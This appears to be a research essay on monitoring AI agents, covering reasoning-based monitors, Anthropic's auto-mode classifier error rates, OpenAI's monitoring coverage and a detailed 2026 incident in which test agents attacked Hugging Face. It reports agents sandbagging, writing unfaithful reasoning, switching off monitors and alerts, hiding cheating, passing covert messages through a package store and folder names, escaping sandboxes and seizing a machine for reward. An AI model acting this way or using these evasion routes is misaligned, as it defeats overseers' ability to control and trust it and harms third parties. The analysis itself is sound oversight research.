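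An agent that cheats usually has to write the cheating code, so a monitor can find the evidence in its actions. But if an agent works out the right answer and submits a wrong one, the only evidence may be in its reasoning. Results on MALT probably overstate how much reading the reasoning helps, because agents instructed to underperform often wrote their plans down openly. Monitors did about as well when METR had a model rewrite the reasoning to be shorter, vaguer, partly in other languages or full of digressions.

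The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, got the opposite result when it had one OpenAI model monitor another. Exame (2026), a Brazilian business magazine, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reviewed records of a simulated security exercise in which GPT-6 Astra had committed violations. The monitor missed 19% of the violations when it had only the record of actions, and 51% when it also had the agent's full reasoning.

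It is unclear how far this result applies elsewhere, because the test covers only one pair of models in one simulation. According to Exame, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) does not give the number of records in the comparison or explain why the monitor got worse. The monitor may have missed more because it became more lenient about everything, in which case it would also have raised fewer false alarms.

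Still, a plausible explanation is that the agent's reasoning offered a convincing excuse for an action that looked bad on its own. *Innocent-looking AI reasoning can make bad behavior harder to catch* (Brodsky, 2026) reports research suggesting that monitoring can fail when the reasoning is the main clue. In the Hugging Face case, METR's investigators similarly noticed that their AI analysts often uncritically adopted the point of view of the agent they were reviewing.

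These findings are consistent if reading an agent's reasoning helps a monitor when the actions reveal little, and hurts when the reasoning explains away something the actions already reveal. A company could then use two checks, one that reads only the actions and one that also reads the reasoning, and act on an alarm from either. With the institute's figures, the two together would miss at most 19% of violations, however correlated their errors were, because the actions-only check catches 81% by itself. Using both would also produce more false alarms than using either one alone.

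An agent's reasoning can also leave out what influenced it. Exame describes an Anthropic experiment from April 2025 in which researchers added hints to test questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint 25% of the time and DeepSeek R1 39% of the time. When the researchers rewarded models for following hints to wrong answers, the models often invented justifications instead of admitting they had used the hints.

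Kerem Zaman and Shashank Srivastava later showed that a hint can shape the written steps even if the model never mentions it. For some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test counted as faithful by other measures. An explanation that omits a hint can therefore still be useful to a monitor, but the monitor shouldn't treat it as complete.

The reasoning that newer models write may be even less useful to monitors. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) measures how much models can work out without writing any reasoning, and how well they can control what they write in it. Better basic training and some design changes let models work out more without writing. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, can give models more control over their written reasoning, as can training on text from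 other models. OpenAI calls both measures imperfect but takes them together as a sign that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning.

In tests that mostly instructed the model to evade monitoring, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra could get past monitors of its reasoning, although it was less likely overall than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate restrictions. The UK institute's tests of unreleased models suggest the same. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many properties that let monitors catch agents are weakening, some faster than they had expected. METR's result on hidden reasoning comes mainly from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so it may not hold for these models.

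### Whether monitors favour related models

In the institute's test, the monitor and the agent came from the same model family, and the institute warns that related models may have similar blind spots. Goel and colleagues had found that AI judges gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own. But those judges graded answers to questions, and judging an agent's actions may be different.

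A monitor might judge an agent more leniently if it identifies the agent as a related model. METR tested something close to this by telling its monitors which model the agent was running on when they checked for underperformance. This information did not change how well the monitors did. The result does not rule out a bias that can occur without identifying the agent's model, in which the monitor accepts a bad argument because it would have produced the same one.

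MALT cannot settle whether monitors are worse at catching models from their own family. All of its examples of instructed underperformance came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and monitors built on Claude models did rather poorly at detecting them. The shared model family could explain the low scores, but so could the prompt, which METR suspects is the cause. METR used the same prompt for every monitor and did not tune it.

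A monitor may miss more bad actions by its own company's agent because of favouritism or shared blind spots, or because that agent is harder to catch. Telling these explanations apart requires testing monitors and agents from at least two companies in every combination. Suppose company A's monitor misses 20% of the bad actions by A's agent and 10% of those by company B's agent. If A's agent is harder to catch, B's monitor should also miss more of that agent's bad actions. If B's monitor instead misses 10% of the bad actions by A's agent and 20% of those by B's agent, each monitor does worse on its own company's agent, and favouritism or shared blind spots become the likelier explanation.

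Hall and Thompson have begun to study whether a model can faithfully audit another model from the same company. Exame reports that OpenAI temporarily asked the UK institute to process the full reasoning only with OpenAI's own models, which the institute says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare. While that restriction applied, the institute could not test whether another company's monitor would miss fewer violations when given the same reasoning.

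### Rare behaviour and disputed labels

About 62% of the reviewed runs in MALT contain behaviour that METR wanted to detect, and exactly half of the responses in AutoMonitor-Bench are examples of misbehaviour. Bad actions are much rarer in ordinary use. METR warns against treating its label counts as base rates, because it chose which tasks to search and which runs to review.

The search can also make the measured miss rate too low. People found many of the cheating runs through odd scores or telling words, which may also make those runs easier for a monitor to catch. The researchers have no test examples of behaviour that neither people nor monitors notice.

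UK AISI built a monitor to count cheating in its own evaluations. It revised the monitor several times to reduce false alarms, then used cheating that people had found by hand to estimate how often the monitor missed it. The institute treats the monitor's counts as lower bounds. That is reasonable if the monitor misses more cases than it falsely flags, but when cheating is rare, even a low false alarm rate can push the count above the true number.

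Agents may also behave differently in a test. According to Exame, OpenAI checked how often six models wrote that they suspected they were in an evaluation. Depending on the model, they did so in 57% to 83.7% of attempts at one test, compared with 4.6% to 23.5% of sampled sessions in which people were using OpenAI's coding agent, Codex. These figures exclude any suspicions the models did not write down.

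OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models that often reasoned about what a test was meant to measure respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable test cases. Models that did better in the test still tended to do better in use. Staged tests may therefore be better for comparing agents than for predicting how often each will misbehave.

People can also disagree about what counts as misbehaviour. An agent that gives up with half its budget left may be sandbagging, or it may have run out of ideas. METR labels what an agent attempted, whether or not it succeeded, and acknowledges that this is sometimes open to interpretation. Yang and colleagues avoided this problem in their specification gaming category by keeping only cases on which both experts agreed. This makes the labels more reliable but removes the doubtful cases, on which a company would most want a good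 second opinion.

Even a small share of wrong labels can distort the results of a monitor test. METR estimates that about 6% (nearly 500) of the 8,229 runs it presumed harmless but did not review are mislabelled. If METR had tested its monitors on these runs, a perfect monitor would have appeared to have a false alarm rate of about 6%, which is more than METR's staff could handle.

Tests of AI monitors need careful construction even if AI judges approve them. Two leading models checked an earlier version of Xu's test and approved all 40 kinds of personal data in it. Xu then found that the other customer's value was larger or later in 25 of the 28 pairs of values that could be ordered. A monitor could have scored well by using that pattern without detecting any leak. Xu rebuilt the test to assign the values in each pair at random, and three of the original findings disappeared.

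## What companies report about AI monitors in daily use

Companies that run agents every day can draw real examples of bad behaviour from their records instead of inventing them. Anthropic and OpenAI have published figures on monitors in daily use. Anthropic lets a classifier approve or block Claude Code's actions in place of the user. OpenAI has AI models look for misbehaviour by the agents it trains, tests and uses internally.

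### How carefully people approve actions

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before running a command or changing a file. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, users accepted 93% of these requests. In August 2026, Anthropic put the figure at 97% and suggested that many people were approving by reflex. The same users were willing to reject Claude's plans, and did so 39% of the time.

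A perfectly careful user would approve 97% of requests if only 3% were bad, so a high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness. To measure how often people approve bad requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor. The testers knew that the vendor was evaluating them, but not which behaviour it was measuring. Once in each session, the vendor replaced the text of a permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after 50 or more requests, while the classifier's rate stayed the same.

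The testers worked in a test environment, so they had less to lose than developers working on their own code. Those developers would probably catch more dangerous commands, but they would have to catch more than six times as many as the testers did to match the classifier.

A second check by these testers would have caught few of the dangerous commands that the classifier missed. The classifier allowed 116, and the testers refused only six of those. If the two had made mistakes independently, the testers would have refused about 16. These commands therefore seem to have been harder for people too, which suggests that a person and a model can also make correlated errors.

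### How auto mode decides

Anthropic calls the classifier-based system auto mode. Many actions never reach the classifier. The agent can read and search files freely. It can also edit files inside the project folder, because users can review those edits with version control, which keeps earlier versions of each file. The user's narrow permission rules still apply, but auto mode suspends rules that allow almost anything, such as approval for every Python program, because they would let the most dangerous commands skip the classifier. Anthropic admits that its list of such rules is incomplete.

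The classifier checks everything else. Anthropic says it runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6, so the monitor and the agent come from the same model family. A quick first stage leans toward blocking, and whatever it flags goes to a slower second stage that writes out its reasoning. The classifier's instructions list more than twenty kinds of action to block, including mass deletion, sending internal data outside and disabling logs.

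The hardest part is deciding what the user authorised. An action can serve the user's goal and still go further than the user would accept. If someone asks the agent to "clean up old branches" (old lines of development in a project), the classifier should not take this as permission to delete the copies on a shared server. Under its instructions, the classifier must treat anything the agent chose by itself as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

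The classifier receives only the user's messages and the agent's tool requests. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the classifier to allow a bad action. It also removes tool results, which may contain planted instructions. When Anthropic put both back, the classifier did worse on real examples of agents overstepping. This fits the UK AI Security Institute's finding that a monitor missed more violations when it also had the agent's reasoning. When Anthropic removed the user's messages as well, the classifier missed the fewest cases of overstepping but blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

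The classifier doesn't see tool results, so if the agent cancels a job that the user never named, the classifier cannot determine whether the agent got the job number from a database or made it up.

When the monitor blocks an action, the agent gets the reason and usually tries a safer route. After three blocks in a row, or twenty in a session, the harness brings in the user. If no user is present, it ends the run instead.

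### Anthropic's own error rates

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 actions from its employees' ordinary use of Claude Code. It measured misses on 52 real actions in which the agent had overstepped, and on 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data.

| | False alarms, ordinary use | Misses, real overstepping | Misses, artificial leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First check alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
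| Both checks | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The second check removes about 95% of the first check's false alarms, but it also clears about one in nine of the real oversteps the first check caught. The 17% figure rests on so few actions that, if they are treated as a random sample, the plausible range is roughly 9% to 30%.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had agreed to it. For example, it might take approval of one action as consent to a similar one later. Anthropic tried rewriting the instructions, but every change did more harm than good. This is a problem for the argument that AI monitors can apply standards that nobody can write out in full, because "what the user agreed to" is one of those standards.

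If each instruction leads to ten acceptable actions, a 0.4% false alarm rate means that about 4% of instructions would run into at least one wrongful block. Most users could tolerate that. But false alarms could also explain a result that Anthropic cites as evidence that auto mode works. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a payroll software company, included a block. At a 0.4% rate, false alarms alone would produce that figure if each session had about 26 acceptable actions.

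### Why an independent test found far more misses

Ji, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Permission Gate*, tested auto mode with 128 prompts they wrote for routine work on software systems. Each prompt made the user's aim clear but did not fully specify which things the agent could touch, how far the effects could spread or how risky the work was. The agent took 253 actions that changed something. Auto mode missed 81% of the actions it should have blocked, compared with Anthropic's figure of 17%.

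Part of the gap exists because about 37% of the 253 actions were edits inside the project folder, which auto mode allows without a classifier check. Such edits can have the same effect as a command that the classifier would have checked. Version control can restore an edited file, but it may not undo the edit's effects elsewhere.

The classifier also did badly on the 160 actions it did judge, blocking 29.7% of the bad ones and 31.9% of the acceptable ones. Because these rates are so close, a block was almost no evidence that an action was bad. A stricter threshold would not solve this, because it would block more of both.

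Ji and colleagues attribute the difference to the workload and do not think their result contradicts Anthropic's. This is convincing because they focused on unclear authorisation, which Anthropic had already identified as the classifier's main weakness. Some of the apparent errors may also be disagreements about the right answer, which are more likely when a request is ambiguous.

The miss rate for an ordinary user depends on how often people give vague instructions, so neither figure measures it. If a fifth of bad actions came from requests like those in the independent test and the rest resembled Anthropic's examples, auto mode would miss about 30% of them. Anthropic has changed the classifier since Ji and colleagues published their test in April 2026, so its current rates may be different.

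### Tests that Anthropic arranged

One of those changes followed a two-week pilot with Apollo Research, which inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding work. Apollo gave Anthropic some of the attacks to improve the classifier and withheld the rest. According to Anthropic, the miss rate across both sets fell from 12% to 7%. On the withheld attacks, the improved classifier caught about half of those the old version had missed, and missed about 2% of those the old version had caught. The improvement therefore carried over to new attacks, unlike most of the gains in Yang and colleagues' experiment with a small open model. Much of the improvement came from giving the classifier more information, such as whether a code repository was public.

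Anthropic also commissioned Trajectory Labs to test 72 scenarios in which planted text was meant to mislead an agent, with ten attempts at each. No attack succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. This is little evidence of how well the classifier works, because even without permission checks, only 0.09% of attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models, or less than one per 720 attempts. The results for OpenAI's Codex better show what a check can add. Attacks on it succeeded 19.03% of the time with full access and 5.83% of the time with Auto-review, OpenAI's equivalent of auto mode. OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these figures.

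Simon Willison (2026) would like more independent confirmation of the result for Claude. *Claude Code Auto Mode Is Not a Security Boundary* reports that an outside researcher got past auto mode, and that Anthropic called its classifier a best-effort measure and not a security guarantee. Anthropic said the real boundary has to come from isolating the agent's computer and controlling its network connections, both of which are jobs for fixed rules.

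Anthropic also compared real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged for review. A model graded the harm in each one. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. This would favour auto mode if the safety systems flagged sessions in both modes equally often. But if they flagged auto mode sessions three times as often, auto mode would have produced slightly more such harm per session overall. People may also choose different modes for different work, which could explain some of the difference.

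Auto mode has spread well beyond the users Anthropic designed it for. Anthropic first presented it as an improvement for people who had turned permission checks off, and "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviewed every action carefully. By November 2026, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode unless someone changed the setting. Anthropic's experiment suggests that few people review carefully for long, which is a good reason for the new default. Anthropic still recommends that people check high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

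### What OpenAI monitors and how fast people find out

OpenAI uses two kinds of AI check on Codex inside the company. Auto-review judges actions before they take effect. A separate monitoring system checks agents' past actions for signs of misalignment, which here means deceiving people, acting without permission or manipulating a test.

In July 2026, the cyber evaluations that led to the attack on Hugging Face were running without this second system, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026). In August, OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* that it was expanding its monitoring of models' reasoning. The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports that by the end of October, the system covered all internal Codex traffic, as well as every evaluation and every reinforcement learning run that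 used a model at least as capable as GPT-6 Astra.

OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes four layers of review. In the first, small classifiers check the model's internal activity for worrying patterns. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that a random 5% of the activity they clear still goes to the second layer, so OpenAI can find some of their misses. There, an AI reviewer reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If it flags something, an AI investigator reconstructs the case and can run code to examine the evidence. For sensitive work, a fourth layer compares the agent's record with network logs before alerting a person, so the decision does not depend only on what the agent wrote.

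Codex traffic skips the first layer. The AI reviewer checks it whenever the agent finishes a turn or condenses its earlier work to save space. A turn can last a long time, so OpenAI is moving toward checking at least every 30 minutes. An agent that acts every ten seconds takes 180 actions in that time, so preventing damage is mostly up to Auto-review and fixed restrictions.

People sometimes learn of a problem within minutes. In September, the system flagged a model that had reached the internet from a training environment that should have been isolated. According to The Tribune, the alert came within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. OpenAI then paused this kind of training for its most advanced models. It had taken much longer to discover two earlier incidents described in Mediafax's *OpenAI dezvăluie șase noi incidente de siguranță AI* (2026), ten days for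 one in May and 22 days for one in July.

The September alert came from frontier training, where OpenAI responds fastest. Diario TI's *Cómo vigilan OpenAI, Anthropic y Google DeepMind a sus propios agentes* (2026) reports that elsewhere alerts reach human responders only during working hours, and that alerts for internal Codex traffic are switched off. A 40-hour week covers less than a quarter of all hours, and an alert raised at six on a Friday evening would wait until Monday. The 18-minute response is therefore evidence of how fast OpenAI can respond when someone is on call, which isn't its usual response time.

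OpenAI also replayed the records of the July attack through its current monitors. The first alert came about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped their isolated environment and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. Diario TI points out that nobody outside the company has published a check of this result. OpenAI had spent three months studying that attack while it improved the monitors, so the monitors may do worse on an attack that looks different.

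### How much of the traffic the monitors cover

METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to OpenAI for three weeks in July and August 2026. Constantin (2026), in *Outside evaluators found ways OpenAI’s agents could slip past its monitor*, reports that the two researchers could read internal code and the monitor's instructions, and interviewed about a dozen employees. They estimated that 75% to 94% of the work agents did with OpenAI's strongest models was eligible for monitoring, as was 99.2% of internal Codex traffic. At the start of their visit, the monitoring did not cover reinforcement learning runs.

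Coverage limits how much even a good monitor can catch. If a monitor misses 10% of the bad actions it reads, and bad actions are equally common in the rest of the traffic, the overall miss rate is:

| Traffic that the monitor reads | Bad actions missed overall |
|---|---|
| 75% | 32.5% |
| 94% | 15.4% |
| 99.2% | 10.7% |

However, monitors do not always review all eligible traffic. METR estimated that a fault left about 10% of eligible Codex traffic unread between May and July, which would have cut actual coverage of Codex from 99.2% to about 89%. OpenAI's staff had already noticed the fault and fixed it during the visit. Bad actions may also be more common in unread traffic, particularly if the company has left monitoring unusual or experimental work until last.

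METR also reports that the two researchers found weaknesses in the monitoring system. OpenAI says it has fixed them, but METR has not verified this. Ghaffary (2026), in *Agents turned off alerts, weakened system that flags AI misbehavior*, reports that OpenAI's coding agents sometimes switched off monitoring or its alerts during routine work. OpenAI says it cannot yet explain this behaviour satisfactorily, but whatever the reason, the monitoring did not meet Anderson's requirement that a check be tamper-proof.

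OpenAI is responding with both more AI monitoring and rules. Zorz (2026), in *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored*, reports that Auto-review now has specific instructions to block attempts to disable the monitors. OpenAI also plans to require a documented argument that monitoring is adequate for every category of work, and to automatically shut down any work that falls short. The shutdown rule looks more dependable than the Auto-review instructions because a program can check whether a monitor is running without interpreting the agent's intentions.

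Anthropic has disclosed less about the coverage of its internal agents. According to Diario TI, the company reviews records after the fact, using monitors weaker than the models they watch, and says it monitors most high-risk internal use but does not publish the percentage. It reads only 0.2% of some traffic. If that traffic contained 100 bad runs, a random sample of this size would have about an 18% chance of including at least one.

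METR reviewed Anthropic's August risk report and agreed that the risk was low, but attributed this mainly to the models' limited abilities and less to the safeguards. If METR is right, the same monitoring could become inadequate as Anthropic's models become more capable.

### Cost and alert load

Computing costs do not seem to be the main obstacle to checking a coding agent's actions. In *Auto mode for Claude Code*, Anthropic expected the check to have at most a small effect on token use, cost and delay. It has since stopped charging users on its individual and team plans for the classifier's usage. Anthropic says that, among business customers who have adopted auto mode, its users submit about 25% more code changes. More productive developers may have been more likely to choose auto mode, so the check may not explain the whole difference.

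Human attention is much scarcer. Mother Jones' *Rest assured* (2026), citing Axios, reports that OpenAI and Anthropic are investigating tens of thousands of incidents in which models got around monitors or other safeguards. Many come from tests the companies set up to provoke such behaviour, and most are not known to have caused tangible harm. Still, if there were 30,000 incidents, reviewing them for half an hour each would take 15,000 hours, or more than seven years for one full-time employee. Half an hour is short for a case that might involve many agents and several days of records.

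OpenAI's investigating agents are meant to reduce this load by deciding which cases a person needs to see. The company also pages its security team immediately only for incidents at the top severity level, which it reserves for a small class of cases. This spares the team constant interruptions, but the cut-off can be too high. According to Zorz, neither of the two coding tasks in which agents weakened the monitoring reached the top level, and nothing stopped either run automatically.

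A lower cut-off would bring more alarms and could recreate the problem auto mode was meant to solve. Anthropic's testers refused fewer dangerous commands as the number of requests grew, and people who review alerts all day may tire similarly. Companies could test for this by occasionally inserting a known bad case and recording whether the reviewer catches it.

### Misses that nobody records

A company cannot count bad actions that neither a monitor nor a person noticed. Anthropic's 52 real examples were actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged later. If another 48 oversteps had gone unnoticed and the classifier had missed half of them, its true miss rate would be about 33%. If it had missed all 48, the rate would be about 57%. Anthropic cannot rule out either figure by studying the 52 actions more closely.

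Changes in the number of alarms are also hard to interpret. During the training of GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's monitors found instructions to hide mistakes or misbehaviour in 2.15% of the summaries that agents wrote for their own later use. For GPT-6 Astra the figure was 0.27%, according to Mediafax. Astra may have behaved better, or it may have been harder to catch, which is plausible because OpenAI found that it can get past monitors of its reasoning. At least some of the improvement is probably real, though, because detection could explain the whole difference only if the monitors caught about an eighth as large a share of Astra's cases as of Sol's.

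Published incidents are even less suitable for estimating how often agents misbehave. OpenAI released six reports in September and warned readers not to treat them as a measure of frequency. The reports do show that certain failures happen outside staged tests, as do the successes that companies describe. Anthropic reports that auto mode stopped an agent from shutting down processes across about two thousand parts of its computing system. The company has an interest in publicising such cases. Its 17% miss rate and OpenAI's report on agents switching off monitoring are more credible because neither company gains much from publishing them.

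OpenAI treats observation of real use as one of three ways to measure alignment, alongside fixed tests and AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour, because each has its own blind spots. Companies could also estimate how often their monitors miss bad sessions by having people read a random sample of sessions without knowing the monitor's verdicts. If the people found 50 bad sessions and the monitor had flagged 40 of them, its miss rate would appear to be 20%. But the true rate would be higher if the people and the monitor tend to overlook the same bad sessions, as Anthropic's testers and classifier did to some extent.

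## What the agent incidents of 2026 show about monitoring

After a serious incident, investigators review the records and find bad actions that nobody noticed at the time. They can then work out whether a monitor missed those actions, no monitor was checking them, or people disregarded an alert. The most detailed reports concern the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by agents that OpenAI was testing.

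### How a test turned into an attack

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each one, an agent must break into a piece of software through one specified flaw and retrieve a secret code called a flag. OpenAI ran the agents in sandboxes, isolated virtual computers without direct internet access, and intended each agent to work alone. The agents could install software from a package store inside the company's network. OpenAI had turned off some of its usual safeguards to measure everything the models could do.

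OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of its models had ever solved 198 of the tasks, and that some tasks may have no solution. Agents that got stuck began leaving each other messages in the package store. Of the tasks they discussed there, 93% were among the unsolved 198, and an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up as any other.

*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents used this improvised message board. Between 8 and 13 July, the agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. Around 95% of the attacking agents ran on a research model that OpenAI never meant to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

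Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task without solving it. They kept going because they expected an automated scorer to read their records and reject a flag obtained the wrong way. Wijk and colleagues think the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked. OpenAI's scorer did not actually check how an agent had obtained its flag. Expecting a check did not stop these agents from cheating, and it led many of them to look for ways to hide their cheating.

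### Why no rule covered the message board

OpenAI tried to isolate the agents from one another by restricting network connections, but they could still leave messages in the package store without exploiting a security flaw. They all needed the store, and OpenAI had given them shared credentials that let them write to it. OpenAI's technical report on the incident traces the first message to 12 May, when an agent in training lacked a file and left a note asking others to upload it. Other agents found such notes and began writing their own.

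An access list would have had the same problem here as with the quarterly report. Writing files to the store was permitted, but this file's purpose made writing it a violation. Someone could have written a rule against using the package store for messages, but only after realizing that it could be used that way.

In early July, heavy use by the agents made the store crash. OpenAI rebuilt it, which erased the board. OpenAI also removed the shared credentials and blocked the routes that the agents had misused. Testing resumed on 7 July. By the next day the agents had a new board, which used a method the repairs had not addressed, writing messages into the names of folders.

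This is good evidence against rules that name particular methods. It is weaker evidence that only an AI monitor could have helped, because a broader fixed rule against separate agents writing to the same service would have covered both boards. OpenAI eventually removed the package store from this research environment. Crude restrictions like this work without judgement, but this one hinders agents that need to install software.

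### Which barriers failed

The sandbox failed on 9 July, when two agents separately gained control of the virtual machines around theirs. One of them then tried to connect to the internet, but a network control blocked it. The agent got around the block by exploiting flaws in the package store, which had its own internet connection for downloading software. OpenAI says these flaws were previously unknown.

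The network control worked on the route it covered, but requests made through the store bypassed it, so in Anderson's terms it was not always invoked. The bypass also made the store part of the security apparatus, and the store was far too complicated for anyone to verify completely.

Hugging Face's defences failed as well. Some of its users had left login credentials exposed online, and the agents combined these with flaws in the company's software. In under 13 hours, the agents went from running code on one machine to administrator access to several groups of machines.

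The attack slowed at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped at the same moment, including all the main coordinators that Wijk and colleagues identified. The investigators think an outside process probably shut them down, but they don't know which one or why. Hugging Face locked out the remaining agents on 13 July. OpenAI does not credit any of its monitors with stopping the attack.

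### The alerts that came before it

OpenAI had several chances to discover what the agents were doing:

| Date | What drew attention | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using the board and reaching the internet | Leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the board |
| 27 June | A security tool detected scanning inside the research network | Staff traced it to the test and the board, and let the test continue |
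| 5 July | A monitoring alert followed the package store's crash | Staff rebuilt the store, and testing resumed two days later |
| 19 July | A security tool flagged unusual requests involving login permissions | Staff began stopping the tests, and linked them to the attack on 20 July |

The June alert came two weeks before the break-in. It was correct, and the responders found the right cause. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the on-call staff still decided the evaluation did not need to stop. A more accurate monitor would not have changed that decision, because the monitor had not missed anything.

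OpenAI has not explained the decision. One commentary, *OpenAI offers straight laced postmortem*, criticizes the company's report for including none of its employees' reasoning. A plausible explanation is that scanning a network looks normal for an agent taking a hacking test. If so, the staff needed more information about what the test allowed, and another alert of the same kind would not have provided it.

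The July outage shows a different failure, in which information available inside OpenAI did not reach the people who could have acted on it. One group had already seen an agent using the board and another had identified it while investigating an alert, yet the leaders responsible for the new incident did not understand its significance. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* likewise emphasises how long the company had known that its models could reach the internet.

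Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, concludes that OpenAI's monitoring was inadequate because the company learned of the breach about a week after it happened. This criticism is fair for the attack itself, since OpenAI describes no alert between 8 and 18 July that led anyone to it. However, the earlier warnings suggest that the response was as much a problem as detection.

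For the most severe alerts, OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. Responders therefore need a good reason to continue, whereas in June the staff asked whether there was enough reason to stop. The June alert was not false, so the new rule would have called for a pause, but only if the system had ranked the alert among the most severe. The rule is especially sensible for tests, because pausing one by mistake wastes some time and computing but does no lasting damage.

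### Whether reading the agents' reasoning would have prevented it

These tests ran without OpenAI's monitors of agents' reasoning. In August, OpenAI said its current monitors would have given its security team more than a day's warning of the break-in, and its later replay of the attack suggested much the same.

The claim that there would have been an alert is plausible, because the agents often wrote plainly that they were exceeding their instructions. One noted that "The user only authorizes target server, not HF infra." A monitor would also have had many chances to catch them, since 76 agents were posting on the July board within six hours of its first message, about two days before the break-in. If a monitor missed 90% of such agents, and its misses were independent, the chance of missing all 76 would be about 0.03%. The misses would not really be independent, since the agents were so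 similar, but a monitor would still have to be almost unable to detect this behaviour to raise no alarm at all.

A day's warning would also have been useful. The first break-in came early on Saturday 11 July UTC, which was Friday evening in San Francisco, where OpenAI is based. With that warning, even a team that answered alerts only during working hours would have had the whole working day on Friday to stop the test.

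The claim, like the replay, may depend on monitors that OpenAI had improved with hindsight, and the outside investigators did not check it. The larger uncertainty is how the staff would have responded to the alert. If they had treated it as they treated the one in June, it would have been logged but the attack would still have gone ahead.

Küsters makes the broader objection in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that detecting misbehaviour in one record is different from raising useful alerts across millions. How serious this is depends on which records the monitor reads. Suppose it reads the records of 20,000 agents taking the test, of which 1,200 use the board. With a 10% miss rate and a 5% false alarm rate, it raises 1,080 real alarms and 940 false ones, so more than half are real. If it reads the records of those same 1,200 agents and a million others doing ordinary work, it raises about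 50,000 false alarms, and only about 2% of all alarms are real.

Telling a serious alarm from a routine one would have been the harder problem in the test. OpenAI calls cheating a common problem in training and evaluations, so many alarms would have been about agents looking up answers. The monitor, or someone reading its output, would have had to pick out the much more serious case of an agent breaking into another company's servers.

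The decision to turn off safeguards doesn't explain why the monitor was absent. A filter that refuses hacking requests would spoil a test of hacking ability, but a monitor that only reads the agents' records and reports to staff, like the silent monitor Lu and Bengio describe, wouldn't change the results until someone intervened.

### Why blocking is harder when agents share what they find

In preliminary experiments on some of the runs from the attack, OpenAI also found that Auto-review would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run. Blocking most dangerous actions helps a lot when agents work separately, but less when they pool their discoveries.

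Suppose 700 agents each try something dangerous once, and the monitor misses 1% of the attempts. If the misses are independent, seven attempts succeed on average, and the chance that at least one succeeds is

1 − 0.99<sup>700</sup> ≈ 0.999

An agent that succeeds can then share its results or stolen credentials with agents whose own attempts the monitor blocked. During the attack, the share of active agents taking part rose from about 20% to over 90% after one agent confirmed a way to read files on Hugging Face's servers.

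The same numbers make detection easier, because if a monitor blocks 693 of 700 attempts, each of those blocks is a sign that something is wrong. A serious block in a large group of agents is therefore a good reason to pause the whole group instead of sending one agent back to try a safer route. OpenAI says it is developing tools that can halt every run of a particular test or type of agent.

The company got even better preliminary results by changing the agents' instructions. With the harness and instructions it uses in its products, the models' tendency to compromise systems outside the test fell to less than 1% of its previous level. With the same reduction, about seven agents would have taken part in the attack instead of 700. That would have made a large coordinated attack less likely, but it would not have stopped those seven.

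### What monitoring could have caught in training

Intervening earlier might have mattered more than a day's warning in July. OpenAI's technical report describes how agents learned during training to search their surroundings for tools they were not meant to use. In one task, an agent had to give a social media post a particular time, but the interface had no way to set it. The agent took control of the machine, changed the time and received a reward for completing the task. This type of behaviour became more common over the course of a training run that contributed to the research model behind the attack.

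A monitor that caught such cases could have let OpenAI withhold the reward, which might have made the July agents less inclined to attack anything. The monitor would have needed good judgement, because developers sometimes want an agent to find an unexpected shortcut. OpenAI acknowledges that this makes it difficult to draw the boundary between wanted and unwanted shortcuts.

OpenAI says it was monitoring the reasoning in many of its most advanced training runs before the incident, but METR's account of its summer visit describes monitoring that did not yet cover reinforcement learning. The two statements conflict unless they concern different monitors or different periods. Either way, nobody stopped the behaviour as it grew more common, and OpenAI measured the trend only when it reviewed the records after the attack.

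### What other AI systems noticed

AI helped Hugging Face detect the attack against it. The company's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) states that Hugging Face detected and analysed the intrusion "largely with AI of our own". OODA Loop's *Security incident disclosure* attributes the detection to a language model that sorted security alerts to find those that needed attention.

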